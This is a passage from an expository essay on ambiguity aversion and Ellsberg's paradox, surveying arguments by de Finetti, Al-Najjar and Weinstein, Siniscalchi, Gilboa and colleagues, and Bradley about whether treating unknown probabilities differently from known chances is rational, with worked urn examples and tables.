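This person thinks red and black are equally likely in both urns but prefers to bet on the known one, because a probability of 0.5 gets more weight there. Ellsberg's proof that no probabilities fit such choices assumed that people choose between bets with the same prizes by probability alone. The method also allows for violations of expected utility, because the known urn's weights differ from the chances. The attitude to ambiguity is the difference between the two curves. When the probability of winning is 0.1, the same person prefers the unknown urn. Trautmann and Wakker note that people often like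 ambiguity in unlikely events and dislike it in likely ones, which is hard to explain with the smooth theory and others like it.

The theorist has to decide which events belong to the same source. In Ellsberg's three-colour problem, a person may give red, black and yellow a probability of one third each and still prefer betting on red to betting on black. A single curve can't give one third two different weights, so red and black must belong to different sources, although all the balls are in the same urn. "Black or yellow" must then belong to the same source as red, because its chance is known. The theorist also has to make a choice about bets that depend on two sources at once. Raiffa's plan to let a coin choose the colour has a probability of one half, but the theorist can't use the formula to value it without first deciding whether to use the coin's curve or the urn's.

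## Whether a rational agent may treat the two differently

Under the source method, a person can think red equally likely in both of Ellsberg's urns and still prefer to bet on the urn whose proportions are known. Whether this preference is a mistake is a question about rational choice, and is easily confused with the philosophical question of whether chance and ignorance differ at all. Anscombe and Aumann took physical chances for granted, but under their axioms a known chance of one half and a degree of belief of one half have the same effect on choice.

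### Whether chances exist

Schmeidler treated an objective probability as a physical quantity, like temperature or momentum. He wrote that making a lottery with given chances is a technical problem "conceptually not different from building a thermometer" (quoted by Marinacci). De Finetti held the opposite view, that "probabilities do not exist", a slogan that Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) later used against theories of ambiguity in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. For de Finetti, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and nothing in an urn or a wheel corresponds to it. If two people disagree about a roulette wheel, one may have examined it more carefully, but the wheel has no true chances for either of them to get wrong.

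Marinacci takes a position in between. He holds that all uncertainty is epistemic as far as a decision is concerned, since even the 1/37 chance of a 17 affects the bettor only through what they know about the wheel. He keeps the two layers for a practical reason: when data and theory suggest a definite list of models, it helps to separate the randomness within each model from the doubt about which model is right. The probabilities within a model then rest on an analogy, in which the person treats next year's inflation, for example, as if it were a draw from an urn. Marinacci concedes that nobody can generally verify that a true model exists.

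We can test these views on a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin, already tossed and covered with a cup, shows heads. For de Finetti, the probability of heads is still one half, because the bettor has learned nothing from the toss. Marinacci's position leads to the same answer, since the bettor's information still supports the same model. Schmeidler's comparison with temperature doesn't settle the answer. If the chance belongs to the method of tossing, it is still one half, but if it belongs to the coin under the cup, it is now either 0 or 1, and the bettor doesn't know which. Under the smooth theory, with φ the square root, the bet is as good as a known 0.5 chance of winning $100 on the first reading and a known 0.25 chance on the second.

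A pseudo-random number generator is harder to classify. This program uses fixed arithmetic to turn a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, going through every number from 0 to 15 before repeating. Suppose a bet pays $100 if the next number is 8 or more.

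For de Finetti, the probability is one half for someone who knows nothing about the program and 0 or 1 for someone who knows the rule and the last number. People who believe in physical chances disagree about its value. If a chance is a long-run frequency, as Richard von Mises thought, it is exactly one half, because eight of the sixteen numbers are 8 or more. If it is a disposition of the whole set-up, as Karl Popper thought, it seems to be 0 or 1, because the program can't produce any other number from the same starting point. On Marinacci's approach, the bettor can treat the program as a roulette wheel until they learn something that makes the analogy fail. In this toy version, odd and even numbers alternate, so a bettor who notices this should stop treating a bet on "even" like a bet on a roulette wheel.

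The framework can accommodate all these views. It requires people to agree on the wheel's chances, but they can disagree about what a chance is. Some versions don't even require the chances to be given in advance.

### The case for treating them alike

The case for equal treatment rests on four main premises:

- The person can rank any two bets.
- All that matters about a result is the prize, not how likely the person was to win it.
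- After learning something, the person chooses according to what can still happen. Decision theorists call this *consequentialism*.
- The person is still willing to carry out the plan that looked best beforehand. This is *dynamic consistency*.

Suppose two bets on Ellsberg's three-colour urn pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, and someone choosing between them learns that it isn't. Consequentialism requires that the choice not depend on what yellow would have paid. Dynamic consistency requires the choice beforehand to match, so it can't depend on that amount either. This is Savage's sure-thing principle, which the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem violate. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi explains that consequentialism and dynamic consistency are together equivalent to the principle and Savage's rule for updating preferences, provided that people value a plan only by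 its result in each state. Together with Savage's other axioms, they imply that the person has a single probability for each event. A bet on the unknown urn must then be worth as much as a bet on a wheel with the same probability of winning.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein defend this conclusion by looking at what happens when ambiguity-averse people make more than one decision. They count a choice as rational if the person would not regret it after hearing its implications explained, without any new information. Their paper, *The ambiguity aversion literature*, appeared in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2009, and the journal also published several responses.

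Their main example, with small changes, fits the urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest black or yellow. A person holds a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. Someone will draw a ball and say whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the person may choose a bet on red or on black that also pays $100. The person follows maxmin, considers every possible mix of black and yellow, and values money in proportion to its amount. The table gives the value of each plan before the announcement, including the yellow ticket, and the value of each bet after it.

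| | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | $33.33 | $66.67 |
| After hearing that the ball is not yellow | $33.33 | $0 |

The person plans to bet on black and then switches to red. Before the announcement, the yellow ticket offsets the risk that there are few black balls, because black and yellow together account for 60 of the 90. Once the announcement rules out yellow, the ticket no longer offsets that risk. Someone with a single probability for each colour wouldn't switch, because if black is more likely than red before the announcement, it is still more likely afterwards.

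The result depends on whether the person foresees the switch. Suppose they can have a bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay $1 for the yellow ticket and the later choice between red and black. Someone who doesn't foresee the switch will pay the dollar, intending to bet on black, and then bet on red. They end up with the bet they could have had for free, and are a dollar worse off whatever the colour of the ball.

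A person who foresees the switch will prefer to choose before the announcement. They would pay up to $33.33 not to hear whether the ball is yellow, although the information is free and relevant to the bet.

People could also force themselves to keep to the original plan, but then their choices would depend on sunk costs, which economics teachers tell their students to ignore. If the yellow ticket costs $30, it is worth buying, because buying it and betting on black is worth $36.67, while betting on red without it is worth $33.33. If the ticket costs $40, it isn't worth buying. So if the ball isn't yellow, they bet on black in the first case and on red in the second. The only difference is that in the first case they have already spent $30 on a ticket that is now worthless.

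Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed rules for updating beliefs that keep people to their plans. In this example, a person who has bought the ticket stops considering any mix with fewer than 15 black balls. On hearing that the ball isn't yellow, they put the chance of black between 1/3 and 2/3, whereas without the ticket they would put it between 0 and 2/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change in response to facts, and the facts about the urn are the same with or without the ticket. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict the theory to kinds of information that don't cause reversals, such as learning whether the ball is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that learning whether it is yellow is nothing unusual, and that a theory of rational choice should say what to do then.

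Al-Najjar and Weinstein keep all four premises and regard Ellsberg's choices as a mistake. In ordinary life, the person who offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it, or can change the odds, so it makes sense to be suspicious. They suggest that people carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. This fits the French experiment, in which most students avoided an urn whose contents nobody knew. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many people in so many countries are misapplying a habit. But errors can be widespread, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein give concern for sunk costs as an example.

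### Giving up one of the two conditions on plans

Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational to end up a dollar worse off whatever happens, but he defends the person who would rather not hear the announcement. The sure-thing principle is equivalent to consequentialism and dynamic consistency together, so anyone with Ellsberg's preferences has to give up at least part of one. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. On his view, the person doesn't object to information itself. If they wait for the announcement, they will know more, but they will choose according to their later preferences instead of their present ones.

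He separates the two effects with a variation on the example. One button pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow, and another pays $100 if it is black. A person who must press one without information presses the first, which is worth $33.33. A person who first hears whether the ball is yellow could press the first button if it is and the second if it isn't, and would then win if the ball is black or yellow. This plan is worth $66.67, so someone who could commit to it would pay up to $33.33 for the information. Without a way to commit, they would press the first button whatever they heard, so the information would be worth nothing to them.

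Siniscalchi compares this to a smoker who throws away their cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected the comparison, because people can change how they think about uncertainty but cannot reason away a craving. Siniscalchi replies that a person who disliked their own preferences on reflection would already have changed them, and that critics who are still embarrassed for the person are expressing their own taste in theories. This defence shows that the person is coherent, but coherence is a rather low standard. Unlike the smoker, who is guarding against a later self with worse judgement, the bettor pays to keep the decision from a later self who knows more.

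Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. It can be reasonable to care about what might have happened. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child. Once the coin has landed, the same preference seems to call for another toss, but most parents would say that the loser has already had a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that the arguments about dynamic consistency also apply to preferences for fairness. Still, the loser's earlier chance is a reason not to toss again, and it is less clear why a worthless yellow ticket should be a reason to bet on black. Siniscalchi similarly worries that if the amount yellow would have paid can affect how ambiguous the other colours seem, then ambiguity does not depend only on a person's information, though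 Ellsberg thought it did.

### Claiming more than the evidence supports

Another group of critics argues that it can be irrational to have a single probability at all. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine that a university announces a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". Are all cydophines abordites? You don't know whether the words refer to enzymes, to structures in an ancient language or to something in algebra, but a Bayesian must give the statement a probability. One half may seem neutral if you consider only whether the statement is true or false, but the answer is one quarter if you treat four possibilities as equally likely: all cydophines are abordites, all abordites are cydophines, the two groups are separate, or they are unrelated.

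The same problem comes up in serious decisions. A health official must decide whether to give newborns a vaccine that prevents some deaths and causes others, and nobody knows how many of either. Gilboa and colleagues don't think it would be rational for the official to pick a number and act as if it were known.

Savage's axioms require a person's preferences to fit together but allow beliefs that ignore the evidence. Someone who starts with a probability of zero that smoking is harmful can satisfy every axiom and never change their mind. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that rational beliefs must also have some justification. When the evidence doesn't support any single probability, this requirement conflicts with the axioms, and there may be no perfectly rational choice. They would sometimes give up completeness and rely on a default, such as standard medical practice. When someone has to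 choose and the theory should cover that choice, they would instead give up the sure-thing principle and use a cautious rule such as maxmin.

Gilboa and Marinacci pose a dilemma. If you have good reasons for your probability, other people should accept it too, which makes it objective. If you don't, it is odd to base an important decision on it. Their imaginary smoker, John, turns down an insurance policy because one website puts his risk of heart disease at 25%, and then finds others that put it at around 50%. But a set of probabilities can also be more precise than the evidence supports. If John decides that his risk is between 25% and 53%, those limits come from the five calculators he happened to find, and a sixth could change them.

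This argument doesn't depend on objective chances. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that on de Finetti's view, an ambiguity-averse person is cautious about something that doesn't exist, since there is no true probability to be ignorant of. But someone who thinks all probability is belief can still see that some beliefs have more evidence behind them than others.

Gilboa and colleagues find the sure-thing principle less convincing in Ellsberg's two-urn problem than in the three-colour one. Applying it there involves the event that the known urn gives black and the unknown urn gives red, or the other way round. The person draws from only one urn, so they never find out whether this event happened. They can choose from only four bets, but the theory requires them to rank 16. An experimenter could easily draw from both urns, so not observing the event isn't much of an objection in a laboratory. It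 is more serious for a government deciding whether to go to war, which can never see what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

People who give up completeness also avoid Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, at least in Truman Bewley's version of the theory. Black is a better bet than red if the urn holds more than 30 black balls and a worse one if it holds fewer, both before and after the person learns that the ball isn't yellow. Since the person doesn't know which is true, they have no preference at either point, so the announcement can't reverse one. The disadvantage is that the theory doesn't determine which bet to take.

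Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, tries to fill this gap. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion don't explain why Ellsberg's choices are rational, but he thinks they should have started from incomplete preferences. In his version of Pascal's wager there are more than 20 jealous gods, and the evidence doesn't favour any one of them. With his payoffs, following a particular faith is better than a secular life only if its god has a probability above 5%. More than 20 gods can't all have a probability that high, so anyone who picks a faith is favouring one god without a reason. Nehring therefore recommends the secular life as the *robust* choice. This reasoning depends on which faiths are on offer, and Nehring accepts that a robust chooser therefore breaks the usual rule that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on what else is available.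 He also suggests that if ambiguity aversion is rational, people may just have to accept the difficulties with plans.

### Chances that are valuable in themselves

Bradley (2015), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, rejects the premise that only the prize matters. His example is a mountaineer who enjoys climbing partly because it is dangerous. A climb with no chance of death or injury would be worth little to her, but one with a high chance would be foolish. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, as Bradley understands it, a chance *x* of something good is worth *x* times as much as the good thing itself. Raising the chance from zero to one third is then worth as much as raising it from two thirds to one. Bradley thinks it is reasonable to value the first increase more.

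He applies this to a small version of the three-colour problem. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. The person thinks the three possible compositions are equally likely. The table gives the chance of winning $100 under each composition, and the average value of the bet if a chance *p* is worth √*p*.

| | Two black | One of each | Two yellow | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
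| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.465 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.798 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

This person prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as most people do. The square root is only one possibility. If U(*p*) is the value of a chance *p*, the two preferences require

2 × U(1/3) > U(0) + U(2/3) and 2 × U(2/3) > U(1/3) + U(1),

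so each extra third of a chance must be worth less than the one before. Bradley calls a person with such values averse to uncertainty about chances, just as someone for whom each extra dollar is worth less is averse to risk with money.

The person seems to violate the sure-thing principle, because the bets on red and black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Bradley answers that the principle doesn't apply, because winning nothing after having had a chance is a different result from winning nothing when there was never any chance. If the urn holds two yellow balls and one of them comes out, a bet on red had a one-third chance of winning and a bet on black had none.

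This is why Bradley says that his account fits Savage's theory but not von Neumann and Morgenstern's. He rejects their measure of how much a chance is worth, but not necessarily their axioms about preferences. With a single prize, the axioms mainly require a person to prefer larger chances to smaller ones, and *p* and √*p* rank chances in the same order. We can therefore tell which is the right measure of value from bets on an unknown urn, but not from bets with known chances. In Bradley's view, anyone who wants to explain Ellsberg's choices must reject Savage's theory, reject von Neumann and Morgenstern's, or call the choices irrational. He thinks most decision theorists have either rejected Savage's theory or called the choices irrational.

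For a single prize, Bradley's formula is the same as Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's. They read φ as an attitude to missing information, while he reads it as part of what a chance is worth. He argues that a dislike of missing information should affect bets on losses as much as bets on gains, but several experiments have found that people seek ambiguity when they stand to lose money. This is some evidence for his reading, but the test is weak because, although he expects people to treat chances of losing money somewhat as they treat the losses themselves, the theory doesn't fix the shape of the curve.

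The two readings also differ on Epstein's bets about which composition an urn has. Bradley doesn't expect the three-colour pattern there, because such a bet pays according to what the chances are rather than giving the person a particular chance of winning. Epstein thought the pattern would be reasonable in these bets too. If careful people do show it there, Bradley's account doesn't explain it.

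Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, discuss Bradley's account as an original case of defending expected utility by redefining outcomes. Savage had also redefined outcomes in his reply to Aumann about Mr. Smith's wife. Both defenses have the drawback that the person must rank impossible acts, such as one that pays $100 to someone who had no chance of getting it.

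Bradley says that people believe in objective chances and care about them, but he doesn't say what those chances are. On his account, what people believe about the covered coin affects what they should pay for a bet on it, as under the smooth theory. De Finetti would have said there was no chance to care about, before or after the toss. Someone who agrees with de Finetti can still be cautious because their evidence is poor, but not for Bradley's reason.
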